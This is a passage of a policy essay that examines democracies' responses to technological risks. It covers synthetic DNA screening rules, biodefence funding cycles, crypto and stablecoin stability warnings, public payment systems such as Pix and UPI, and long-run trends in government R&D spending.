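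Even before the trial, experts disagreed about how soon AI could help people create dangerous pathogens. War on the Rocks contrasts two forecasts. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could give instructions for designing lethal pathogens within two to three years, a period that has now ended. In March 2025, the US National Academies suggested that current limitations ruled out AI-designed pandemic pathogens in the near term. The trial's results don't support the idea that mid-2025 models had put a pathogen within reach of most novices, but the trial was too small to exclude a dangerous improvement in a few novices' abilities.

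### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Most people who wanted to build a virus would still need physical DNA or RNA (nucleic acids), whatever a chatbot told them. Laboratories routinely order these to specification from specialist companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that in synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. American guidance also recommends that customers verify anyone they pass a sequence of concern to, and that all parties keep records, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

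Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily for years. But screening adds staff costs and delays some orders, so a competitor that doesn't screen can be cheaper and faster. The most worrying customers have an obvious reason to choose a supplier that doesn't screen.

Sources disagree about how much a few such competitors matter. ChinaTalk argues that a single lightly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the American policy institute IFP, estimates that screening by roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would be enough to reduce the risk meaningfully, provided that customers can't tell which ones screen. An attacker who has to guess may be caught or give up. Which view is right therefore depends on how well that information stays hidden, and a patient attacker could probably uncover some of it. Reaching 80% would also require suppliers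 in other countries to screen. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China. Some of them do screen, but if none did, the worldwide share could not exceed 66%.

Benchtop synthesisers further complicate screening because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. The check has to happen when the manufacturer sells the machine, or inside the machine each time somebody uses it.

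AI may also weaken these checks. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a Microsoft-led team used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins, and screening software missed many of the new versions. After the makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to still work. The team ran the test entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful.

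### From voluntary advice to a condition of funding

In 2002 scientists showed that they could build poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This warning came from a demonstration, not an attack or accident, and the US government first issued guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the guidance was only a voluntary "best practice". Officials revised it in 2023, and under President Biden's executive order on AI they made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024.

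In May 2025 Trump's order on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff complained to the White House that more than 400 days had passed with no sign of a new one (Ossoff (2026)). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had asked for mandatory screening that month, in an open letter also signed by leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, a policy group, is not a neutral source, because it helped to organise the letter and wanted legislation. Still, the letter is an unusually clear case of technologists asking a democracy for a specific rule with support from leaders of the industry it would regulate.

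The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) or more, and keep records for at least eight years. Apart from limited offline use, new benchtop machines must run only jobs authorised by approved screening software. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

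The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, it binds only recipients of federal money, so privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. A later president can also change it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of an article in *Science*, reports the views of three American specialists who welcomed the policy but found weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt thought important terms were still vague and that the minimum length left a gap. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the rule doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that manufacturers are encouraged but not obliged to take them back. Drew Endy doubted that the standards agency NIST, which must do much of the work quickly, would get the money for it.

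A new law could close the largest gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Department of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The House has a related bill. Both bills have bipartisan support, but they will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

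Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for suppliers in the EU. It was not yet law in autumn 2026, and Austrian legislators were still discussing it on 7 October, focusing mainly on competitiveness and bureaucracy, as OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports.

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, especially in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread because foreign suppliers want American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but suppliers with only local customers would have no such incentive.

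### Does the money disappear after each shock?

Total American biodefence spending peaked in 2005, then settled at very roughly $5 billion to $6 billion a year, well below the peak but several times the level before the anthrax letters. This only partly fits the cycle of panic and neglect that people who work on pandemics often complain about, in which governments spend heavily after a disaster and then lose interest.

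US federal funding for local health preparedness has fallen sharply since the early 2000s. The CDC's emergency preparedness grants to states and cities fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $735 million in 2024. Prices rose by about 74% in that time, so the grants lost about 55% of their real value. A similar programme for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2003 to about $305 million in 2023, a real cut of nearly two-thirds. One likely reason that funding for research and vaccines has held up better is that laboratories and vaccine makers have contracts to defend, whereas a county that loses two disease investigators attracts little attention in Washington.

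Stockpiles also run out or expire unless someone keeps paying to replenish them. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. It also once held about 20 million doses of a newer smallpox vaccine that works against mpox, a related disease. When mpox reached the country in May 2022, nearly all of those doses had expired and about 2,400 were ready to use. The original investment was still worthwhile, because without it there might have been no such vaccine to order.

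The United States has sometimes funded pandemic preparedness before an outbreak reached it. In November 2005, after H5N1 flu spread from birds in Asia to birds in Europe, President Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. Congress provided about $6 billion, although no American had caught the virus. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans but did not lead to lasting investment on the scale officials wanted. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and early warning. Congress never funded the plan, though it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which the Trump administration left largely unstaffed in 2025.

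Fading memory does not explain all of the recent American cuts. In August 2025, with the last pandemic still recent, the health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It had already cancelled an agreement with Moderna that included a bird flu vaccine. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., objected to the technology itself, saying that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a view that most vaccine scientists reject. The main advantage of mRNA in an emergency is that a manufacturer can adapt a vaccine to a new virus within weeks. The White House also proposed cutting funding for the CDC's wastewater monitoring, which can detect an outbreak before many people see a doctor, from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

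Public investment rose and fell faster in Europe. The EU set aside €5.3 billion for health in 2021–27, more than ten times the budget of the previous programme, then took back €1 billion in 2024 to pay for other priorities. Britain put over £200 million into a national centre for vaccine manufacturing and sold it to an American company in 2022, when the pandemic was barely over.

Two American reports propose spending more, for different purposes. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, asked for at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to keep American companies from falling behind China's. Most of this would be capability infrastructure. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center by President Biden's former homeland security adviser, Sherwood-Randall, and her team, gives more weight to protection.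 It recommends nationwide monitoring for pathogens, better ways to trace an attack to its source, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. These measures are meant to make an attack less attractive by helping the victim detect it early and contain it.

The two groups also differ on how to protect the biotechnology industry. The Belfer report proposes making it a formal critical infrastructure sector, with federal agencies responsible for it. The commission backs a bill that would have officials improve the industry's protection within existing sectors, as described in National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

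Sherwood-Randall's most direct answer to the spending cycle is a trust fund for biological early warning. It would provide several years of funding at a time, matching grants for states and cities, and emergency money that is released automatically. Laboratories could keep trained staff between outbreaks, and officials could respond in the first weeks of an outbreak without waiting for Congress. But Congress would have to create the fund, and a later Congress could drain it.

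## How have democracies responded to warnings about cryptocurrencies?

Regulators fear that cryptocurrencies could cause a financial crisis, not mass death. Cryptocurrencies are still useful for judging official warnings, because some of the failures regulators worried about have happened and researchers can see how far the losses spread.

### How losses could reach ordinary finance

Trouble in crypto markets can spread most simply through banks. A bank that owns bitcoin loses money when the price falls, and the loss reduces its capital, the shareholders' money that protects depositors. A bank can also depend on deposits from crypto companies, which may all withdraw their money at once.

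Losses can also spread through borrowing. An investor who borrows to buy bitcoin usually pledges it to the lender. If the price falls far enough, the lender sells the bitcoin, which lowers the price further and forces other borrowers to sell. The FSB's *Assessment of Risks to Financial Stability from Crypto-assets* (2022) found contracts that let investors take positions worth up to 125 times their own money, although such positions were reportedly small. At that ratio, a price fall of 0.8% wipes out the investor's stake. The losses reach other markets if investors sell shares or bonds to repay what they owe.

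The third route is a run on a stablecoin, which forces the issuer to withdraw bank deposits or sell government debt. According to iProUP's *Organismo internacional advierte que stablecoins representan un "riesgo sistémico"* (2026), the FSB is concerned that the tokens trade day and night while the markets for their reserves close. Holders can therefore rush to redeem their tokens at the weekend, when the issuer cannot sell its reserves to pay them.

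Countries with weak currencies face a slower danger. ECO (2026), citing research by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that cross-border stablecoin flows rose from $12 billion in the first quarter of 2020 to $316 billion in the first quarter of 2025. People in these countries could replace local money with dollar stablecoins, and their central banks would then lose some influence over prices and credit, even without a run or crash.

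### A run on a $100 billion stablecoin

Suppose an issuer has sold $100 billion of tokens. It holds $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in Treasury bills (US government debt that matures within a year). It also has $300 million of capital to absorb losses. A rumour then leads holders to redeem $30 billion of tokens within a few days.

1. The issuer pays out its $10 billion of cash and must raise the other $20 billion by selling bills.
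2. If buyers offer 0.5% less than the usual price, the issuer has to sell about $20.1 billion of bills to raise $20 billion. It loses about $100 million, a third of its capital.
3. At the new price, its remaining bills are worth about $350 million less than before. The total loss is $450 million, or 0.5% of the original $90 billion, which is more than all its capital.

The issuer now owes $70 billion and has assets worth $69.85 billion, a gap of only about a fifth of a cent per token. But holders who redeem early receive a full dollar and leave the loss to the others, so every holder has a reason to redeem quickly.

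This example is pessimistic in some respects. A 0.5% fall in the price of a three-month bill means that its annual yield has jumped by about two percentage points, which is rare. An issuer that can wait for its bills to mature loses nothing. The Treasury bill market is also worth more than $6 trillion, so it could normally absorb a $20 billion sale easily.

The danger is greater when other investors need cash too. In March 2020, so many of them sold Treasury debt at once that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, bought more than $1 trillion of it to keep the market working. The danger also grows with the stablecoin market, which could reach $2 trillion by 2028, according to a forecast cited in bin.ua's *ЄЦБ вбачає в стейблкоїнах системну загрозу для європейських банків*. In the same proportions, a run on $2 trillion of tokens would force issuers to sell $400 billion of bills.

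### What the authorities warned

The European Central Bank (ECB) published its first report on virtual currencies in 2012, when bitcoin was three years old. In *Crypto-Assets*, the ECB Crypto-Assets Task Force (2019) judged the risks to financial stability "limited or manageable" because the crypto market was small and had few links with banks. But it admitted that it had no hard data on how much crypto banks held, and it expected the links to grow. It proposed that banks subtract any crypto they owned from their core capital, so that shareholders would bear the whole loss if the price fell to zero.

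By February 2022 the FSB was more worried. Crypto-assets had peaked at $2.6 trillion in November 2021, about 1% of the world's financial assets. The FSB still found that banks had limited exposure and that earlier price falls had not spread beyond crypto markets. But it warned that the danger could "rapidly escalate" and compared crypto with American subprime mortgages before 2008, where the known exposure was small but the risk was large. It also said that stablecoins were vulnerable to sudden runs. One of the largest stablecoins collapsed three months later.

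The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, issued its main warning in October 2022, that crypto could endanger the American financial system if it grew or became more closely connected to traditional finance without proper regulation. The council asked Congress for new powers over trading in crypto-assets that are not securities and a law on stablecoins.

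In all three warnings, the authorities said crypto could become dangerous if certain things happened, and did not predict a crisis by a particular date. The warnings are therefore hard to prove wrong, but the authorities did identify the right things to monitor.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) repeated its warning about stablecoin runs to the G20 on 12 October 2026 (Swissinfo, *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos soberanos*, 2026). The FSB put the value of all stablecoins at about $300 billion, unchanged from a year earlier, with 99% linked to the dollar. Authorities still lack good data on stablecoins. *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261012)* (kiffmeister, 2026) says they depend on private companies whose methods are opaque, and often cannot tell where holders live or how holders use the tokens.

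The ECB warned in November 2025 that a run on either of the two largest stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, could trigger rapid sales of US Treasury debt, though it expected less effect on the euro, according to Exame's *BCE faz novo alerta sobre stablecoins e vê 'riscos à estabilidade financeira'* (2025). A year later, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) listed AI valuations, public finances, and geopolitical and trade tensions as the headline risks. Other ECB research that month found that 5% of euro area consumers held stablecoins in August 2025 and that the current risk to stability was limited, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds stablecoins reach 5% of euro area consumers in survey* (2026).

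The American council, by contrast, stopped listing digital assets as a vulnerability in its December 2025 annual report. Congress had passed a stablecoin law by then, which partly justified the change. But the council had new leaders, under a president who had promised to support the industry, and Congress had not passed the wider law on crypto trading that the council had requested in 2022.

### Terra, FTX and two later shocks

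TerraUSD, a stablecoin worth about $18 billion, depended mainly on a second token, Luna, to keep its price at a dollar. Holders could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna. When they lost confidence in May 2022, so many did this that the supply of Luna soared and its price fell almost to zero. Holders of the two tokens lost about $40 billion. The damage spread to crypto lenders and a large hedge fund, and several of these firms went bankrupt. Holders of USDT redeemed about $10 billion over the following weeks, and its issuer paid them. Terra had few conventional reserves to sell, so its failure did not test whether a stablecoin's forced sales of Treasury bills would disrupt the market for them.

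FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt in November 2022. It had secretly let a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, use customers' money, and much of that firm's wealth was in a token FTX had created. About $8 billion of customers' money was missing. Most customers eventually recovered the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy, but they did not benefit from the later rise in crypto prices.

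This time the damage reached Silvergate, a small Californian bank that had built its business on crypto companies. Their deposits fell from $11.9 billion to $3.8 billion in the last three months of 2022. To cover the withdrawals, Silvergate sold $5.2 billion of bonds at a loss of $718 million. It announced in March 2023 that it would close, and it repaid its depositors in full. Four days after the announcement, regulators closed the much larger Signature Bank. About a fifth of its deposits came from crypto clients, but it also depended on other large, uninsured deposits, so crypto was only one cause of its failure.

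In the same week, the failure of an ordinary bank disrupted crypto. Silicon Valley Bank failed after losses on bonds and a run by technology companies, and Circle disclosed that it had $3.3 billion of USDC's roughly $40 billion in reserves there. Even if Circle had lost all of that money, the remaining reserves would have covered about 92 cents per token. USDC nevertheless fell to about 88 cents over the weekend, while Circle could not process redemptions normally. It recovered after the US government guaranteed all deposits at the bank. That public rescue was meant for other people, but it was the only reason USDC holders who waited lost nothing.

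The sell-off of 10 October 2025 began when President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions within about a day, affecting some 1.6 million traders, and bitcoin fell by roughly 14% from its high that day. USDe, a token pegged to the dollar, dropped to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. American shares also fell by 2.7% in response to the same tariff threat. Crypto lost over $1 trillion in value during the six weeks after its early October peak, but no significant bank failed as a result.

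### Was the danger exaggerated, or did caution work?

One reading of these events is that regulators exaggerated the danger. Crypto lost roughly two-thirds of its value between late 2021 and the end of 2022, and most people who owned none would hardly have noticed. By October 2025 large investment companies were selling bitcoin funds to the public, which linked crypto more closely to ordinary finance than in 2022, but the losses still stayed mostly within crypto.

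The losses may instead have stayed within the crypto industry because regulators had kept banks out. From late 2021, American banks needed their supervisor's approval before starting most crypto business. A 2022 accounting rule also made it expensive for them to hold crypto for customers. The two American banks closest to the industry both failed within months of FTX's collapse, which suggests that a crash would have done more harm if many banks had been as close to it.

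This second reading seems more persuasive for 2022 and 2023, but regulators don't deserve all the credit. Many banks and investment managers would have avoided such a volatile asset anyway. The FSB's 2022 report attributed mainstream managers' lack of interest partly to high volatility and a shortage of regulated products and services. The international capital standard for banks' crypto holdings was not yet in force, so it cannot explain the result.

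The October 2025 sell-off is evidence against the more alarming views of bitcoin, since it happened after American officials had removed several of the barriers. It is much weaker evidence about stablecoins, because no issuer has yet faced a run that forced it to sell a large share of its Treasury bills in a market already under stress.

### New rules, and new links with banks

The EU adopted the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) in 2023, and it has applied in full since the end of 2024. Crypto companies must get a licence, and stablecoin issuers must hold reserves and redeem tokens at face value. Issuers may not pay interest, partly to discourage people from moving their savings out of banks.

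MiCA also requires stablecoin issuers to keep at least 30% of their reserves as bank deposits, or 60% if regulators class the token as significant. If the issuer in the illustration had held $60 billion in deposits, it could have met $30 billion of redemptions without selling any bills. But banks would have lost $30 billion of deposits within days, and a bank failure could have damaged the stablecoin, as happened to USDC. The ECB wants to replace the deposit minimums with liquidity requirements, which would make issuers hold assets they can quickly turn into cash. It repeated that call in November, according to Cryptured's *ECB repeats stablecoin reserve liquidity reform call* (2026), but legislators have not adopted the change.

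Some stablecoins have one issuer inside the EU and another outside, with interchangeable tokens and separate reserves. In a crisis, holders everywhere might try to redeem in the EU, where their rights are stronger, and exhaust the reserves there. MEXC News' *EU Watchdog Warns of “Urgent” Stablecoin Threat, Citing Systemic Shock Risk* cites unnamed people who said that the European Systemic Risk Board had endorsed a ban on such arrangements in September 2025. The Board's recommendations are not binding.

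In December 2022, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, agreed strict rules on crypto holdings. Unbacked crypto such as bitcoin has a risk weight of 1,250%. Banks must normally have capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, so a bank must fund every dollar of bitcoin with a dollar of capital (8% of 1,250% is 100%). This has almost the same effect as the ECB task force's 2019 proposal. The standard also limits a bank's total holdings of the riskiest crypto to 2% of its main capital.

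Governments have been reluctant to apply the Basel standard. The Basel Committee postponed it by a year, to January 2026. Shortly before that date, AllMind reported that the standard still lacked firm support from the United States and Britain and that the committee might reconsider it. The rules most relevant to the fear that cryptocurrency losses could spread through banks are therefore among the least settled.

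The main American response is the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025. It requires stablecoin issuers to hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash, bank deposits or Treasury debt maturing within 93 days, for every dollar of tokens. Issuers must publish their reserves every month and may not pay interest. If an issuer goes bankrupt, token holders have a priority claim on the reserves. Regulators had until July 2026 to write the detailed rules, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation alone produced a 190-page document, according to CryptoNinjas' *$315B Stablecoin Market Faces BIS Warning as Dollar Tokens Threaten Finance Stability*. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, so it has not yet faced a crisis. Trading platforms have until July 2028 to stop offering most unapproved stablecoins to Americans.

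Legal recognition should make individual stablecoins safer. A token like TerraUSD could not qualify under the American law, and an issuer that holds short-dated bills has less to lose if their price falls. But recognition may also encourage banks to issue tokens and hold the reserves behind them, and persuade more people to use them. An ECB working paper described by bin.ua links the growth of stablecoins to lower retail deposits and less lending to companies. The reserves may return to banks as large deposits from issuers, but issuers can withdraw these much faster than thousands of households would withdraw their savings.

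So far, stablecoins have not grown as supporters hoped and critics feared. On the FSB's figures, they were worth about as much in mid-2026 as a year earlier. At that size, the new reserve rules probably reduce the risk more than the closer links with banks increase it. At $2 trillion that could change, and it would matter whether issuers could turn their reserves into cash quickly in a crisis. The head of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, has suggested giving issuers of the most widely used stablecoins accounts at the central bank. An issuer could then pay holders without selling bills or drawing down deposits at commercial banks, but it would become more dependent on the state.

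Most jurisdictions in the FSB's latest review had not finished rules for stablecoins, the part of crypto with the most direct link to government debt. Adrian reports in *Krypto Prognose* that 11 jurisdictions had final rules for crypto-assets in general and only five had them for stablecoins. He gives the total examined as 37, while iProUP gives 28.

### Public payment systems

Governments can also offer the public a better way to pay. The most successful examples do not use crypto. Brazil's central bank launched the payment system Pix in November 2020 and required the larger banks to join. Pix moves money between ordinary accounts within seconds at any hour, and individuals normally pay nothing. More than 150 million people use it. In 2024, individuals and companies made over 63 billion Pix payments, about 300 per person in Brazil.

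India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) began in 2016. A non-profit company set up by the central bank and commercial banks operates it, and people use it mostly through private apps. It handled about 172 billion payments in 2024, or roughly 120 per person. Both systems show that large democracies can build digital infrastructure without relying on a private company to create the network.

Public payment systems also have drawbacks. Although UPI is a public network, two private companies, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle more than 80% of its payments. In 2025 hackers broke into a Brazilian technology supplier and used Pix to steal at least 800 million reais (about $145 million) from financial institutions. Privacy is also politically sensitive. In January 2025 the Brazilian government withdrew a rule on reporting payments to the tax authority after false rumours spread that it planned to tax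 Pix.

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) gives the user a direct claim on the central bank instead of a deposit in a commercial bank. The first three countries to launch one nationally were the Bahamas, Nigeria and Jamaica, all of which hold competitive elections, although Plurality says authoritarian governments "plow ahead" with CBDCs while democracies are "only beginning explorations". Launching early was no great advantage, because few people in these countries have used the new money. An IMF study found that 98.5% of Nigeria's CBDC wallets were inactive in a typical week during the first year.

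The ECB intends to issue a digital euro. Under its October 2025 timetable, a pilot could begin in mid-2027 and the first issuance could follow in 2029 if EU legislators adopted the necessary law during 2026. The ECB expects to spend about €1.3 billion on development and then about €320 million a year.

Banks object that customers would move their deposits into the digital euro, especially in a crisis, when a claim on the central bank looks safest. The ECB therefore plans to cap each person's holdings. Its analysis found that if the cap were €3,000, an extreme run could still take up to €700 billion out of banks, about 8% of households' instant-access deposits. This objection does not apply to Pix or UPI, which only move deposits between banks.

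The ECB says that only the payer and the recipient would know the details of an offline payment, and that it could not directly identify people from online payments. Critics doubt that a later government would respect such limits. In January 2025, Trump cited privacy, financial stability and national sovereignty in an order prohibiting federal agencies from creating or promoting a CBDC. The House of Representatives passed a bill to ban one in July 2025, by 219 votes to 210.

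The stablecoins his administration prefers are not especially private either. Many transactions appear on public ledgers, and under the GENIUS Act, issuers must be able to freeze tokens when the law requires it. The United States has a public instant payment system, FedNow, but it handled only about 1.5 million payments in 2024, fewer than Pix handles in an average 15 minutes.

Public payment systems probably do little to reduce the risk of a crypto crisis. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, ranked India first and Brazil fifth in the world for crypto adoption in 2025, despite their public payment systems, UPI and Pix. The ranking favours large countries, but it doesn't suggest that good public payment systems reduce interest in crypto. Many people buy crypto to speculate, to hold dollars or to send money abroad, and a fast domestic payment system serves none of those purposes.

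Pix and UPI have other benefits that can justify their cost. They make payments cheaper and give people without credit cards a way to pay online. The digital euro is partly meant to increase Europe's political independence, since foreign companies such as Visa and Mastercard process about two-thirds of euro area card payments. It could also limit the spread of dollar stablecoins in everyday European payments. But people who hold stablecoins to trade crypto would still have reason to keep them, and a digital euro would not help stablecoin issuers sell Treasury bills during a run.

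## Have democracies stopped paying for new technology?

Pix and UPI are exceptions to the pattern that Plurality describes, in which most democratic governments leave private companies to develop information technology. The book's main statistical evidence is the fall in public spending on research and development (R&D) as a share of national income. R&D includes basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular use in view; applied research, which has a practical aim; and experimental development, which turns results into new or better products.

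### Sixty years of American research spending

In 1964 the US federal government paid for R&D worth 1.86% of GDP, or 67% of all R&D done in the country. By 2022 federal funding had fallen to 0.63% of GDP and 18% of the total, while businesses' share had risen from 31% to 75%. These figures come from *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency whose data go back to 1953. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) estimates that federal funding was again 0.63% of GDP in 2024.

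Weyl and Tang print a chart from an earlier edition of these statistics, so the American part of their claim has a sound source. But the series peaks in 1964, during the missile race and the Moon programme. In 1953 federal funding was 0.71% of GDP, not much above today's level. Most of the decline was over by 2000, when funding was 0.66%. It rose to 0.87% in 2009, when Congress was spending heavily to fight a recession, and has stayed between 0.62% and 0.69% since 2014. Weyl and Tang date the decline to "recent decades", which fits the 1970s and 1990s better than the years in which today's AI companies developed.

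The government's share of all R&D is harder to interpret, because it also falls when companies spend more. The federal share dropped from 67% to 18% as federal funding fell from 1.86% of GDP and business funding rose from 0.86% to 2.59%. Either change alone would have reduced the share to about 40%, so the growth of private research contributed about as much to the drop as the decline in public research relative to the economy.

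### How spending rose while its share fell

Federally funded R&D in the United States fell by two-thirds as a share of GDP, from 1.86% in 1964 to 0.62% in 2023, because it grew more slowly than the economy. After inflation, this spending was about 1.8 times as large in 2023 as in 1964, while the economy was about 5.4 times as large.

The amounts below are in constant 2017 dollars and come from NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. The 2023 figures are estimates.

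| Year | Federal funding, % of GDP | Federal funding, $ billion | Business funding, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 0.71 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| 1964 | 1.86 | 78.4 | 36.2 |
| 1975 | 1.10 | 66.7 | 56.9 |
| 1987 | 1.21 | 110.3 | 117.8 |
| 2000 | 0.66 | 92.5 | 255.7 |
| 2009 | 0.87 | 142.0 | 278.5 |
| 2015 | 0.65 | 122.8 | 342.4 |
| 2023 | 0.62 | 141.0 | 580.0 |

Federal funding fell by about 20% between 1966 and 1975, by 16% between 1987 and 2000, and by nearly 14% between 2009 and 2014. Each time, it later recovered to roughly its earlier level or higher. The 2026 edition revises the figure for 2023 to $142 billion and estimates $148 billion for 2024, which would probably be a record. NCSES warns against combining editions to measure trends, so the exact size of the latest increase is uncertain.

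The population also grew, from about 192 million in 1964 to 335 million in 2023. Adjusted for economy-wide inflation, federal R&D funding per person was therefore about $410 in 1964 and $420 in 2023. If the cost of laboratories and scientists rose faster than prices overall, the same inflation-adjusted amount now buys less research.

### Where the federal money used to go

Federally funded R&D in companies accounts for three-quarters of the decline in federal R&D spending relative to GDP. It fell from about 1.06% of GDP in 1964 to 0.12% in 2023, and from 57% of federal R&D money to 20%. Much of the 1964 work was on weapons and spacecraft. Over the same period, federally funded research at universities rose from about 0.15% of GDP to 0.19%.

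This weakens the idea that the American government has turned away from science, but gives some support to the book's argument about technology. Part of the early computer industry grew through military contracts, with the government as both funder and first customer. University grants pay for ideas and training, but do much less to create companies that can manufacture something.

The federal government also remains the largest funder of American basic research. It funded 40% of that research in 2024, compared with 34% for businesses, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Federal agencies put 24% of their R&D commitments into basic research in fiscal year 2024, whereas basic research made up only 6% of the R&D that companies carried out in 2023. Companies have been catching up, but if the government withdrew now, it would leave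 a large gap in the research furthest from becoming a product.

Some of this money pays to train people who later build private technology. In 2024 the federal government supported a quarter of full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, paid for half of the federally supported graduate students in mathematics and computer science. Weyl and Tang's claim that governments have played "virtually no role" in the breakthroughs behind today's large AI models may be fair about who built the models, but it omits the public funding for some of the builders' education.

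### Are governments cutting now?

Recent figures for US federal research funding show different trends because they measure different stages of spending. NCSES surveys the organisations that do the research, and the federal money they reported using rose in 2024. Gowder, writing for the research policy organisation SSTI, instead looks at obligations, the sums that agencies commit to spend. These were roughly flat in cash terms in the 2025 fiscal year, and 13% lower than in 2021 after inflation. A laboratory can take several years to spend a grant, so a cut in commitments can reduce its spending later.

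The two methods have disagreed before. For 2009, agencies reported committing $141 billion to R&D, while the organisations doing the work reported about $127 billion of federal funding (NCSES, *National Patterns of R&D Resources*, 2026). Almost all of the gap was in money for businesses. NCSES says that better survey methods and revised definitions have since narrowed it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, also tracks government R&D budgets, which are set before the money is spent. Only nine members had reported comparable budgets for 2025 by March 2026. Among them, budgets fell by more than 5% after inflation, and the American budget fell by 7.9%, according to the OECD (2026). The earlier American decline happened mostly because the economy grew faster than research spending, but this is an actual cut. If it lasts,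 spending should also begin to fall over the next few years.

### Other democracies and China

The book says public R&D has declined as a share of GDP in "the great majority" of developed democracies. Its footnote is weak support for such a broad claim. Most of the works it lists are books about innovation, automation and growth, and one of its three data sources measures R&D spending by all funders, which can rise while public spending falls.

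OECD's *Research and development* finds that government R&D budgets across the OECD have fallen in recent years. In 2024 they fell by 4.1% after inflation, having risen by 0.7% in 2023, according to an OECD release reprinted by Fruit Processing, a trade publication. But two years of budgets cannot show what happened over several decades, and the combined figure depends heavily on the United States, the OECD's largest member.

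Governments have also changed which research they fund. The OECD (2025) reports that research budgets for health and for advancing knowledge (outside general university funding) grew fastest during the Covid-19 pandemic, then fell in 2023. That year research budgets for energy and the environment rose by 29.1%, and those for defence rose by 16.1% to $107.7 billion. In 2024 the energy and environment budgets fell by 8%, while defence research budgets grew by 11.5% in the EU and 17.9% in Japan. Governments seem to move research money towards the latest emergency, much as they did when biodefence budgets grew after the anthrax letters.

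China's share of the world's R&D spending rose from 5% in 2000 to 30% in 2024, while the American share fell from 39% to 29%. The National Science Board estimates that China outspent the United States for the first time in 2024, with $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion after adjusting for differences in prices. The margin is less than 2%, and the estimates could change.

Relative to the size of its economy, though, China still spends less than several democracies:

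| Economy | Total R&D, % of GDP, 2024 or latest year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 5.1 |
| Taiwan | 4.1 |
| Japan | 3.6 |
| United States | 3.4 |
| Germany | 3.1 |
| China | 2.7 |
| EU average | 2.1 |

These totals combine public and private money, so they cannot confirm the book's claim that the Chinese government has dramatically raised its own R&D spending as a share of GDP. The line between public and private spending is also less clear in China, where the state owns many large companies and can influence what private ones study. The table does show that a democracy can sustain a high level of combined public and private research spending. South Korea and Taiwan spend a larger share of GDP on R&D than China does, while the EU spends a smaller share.

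### What the research figures leave out

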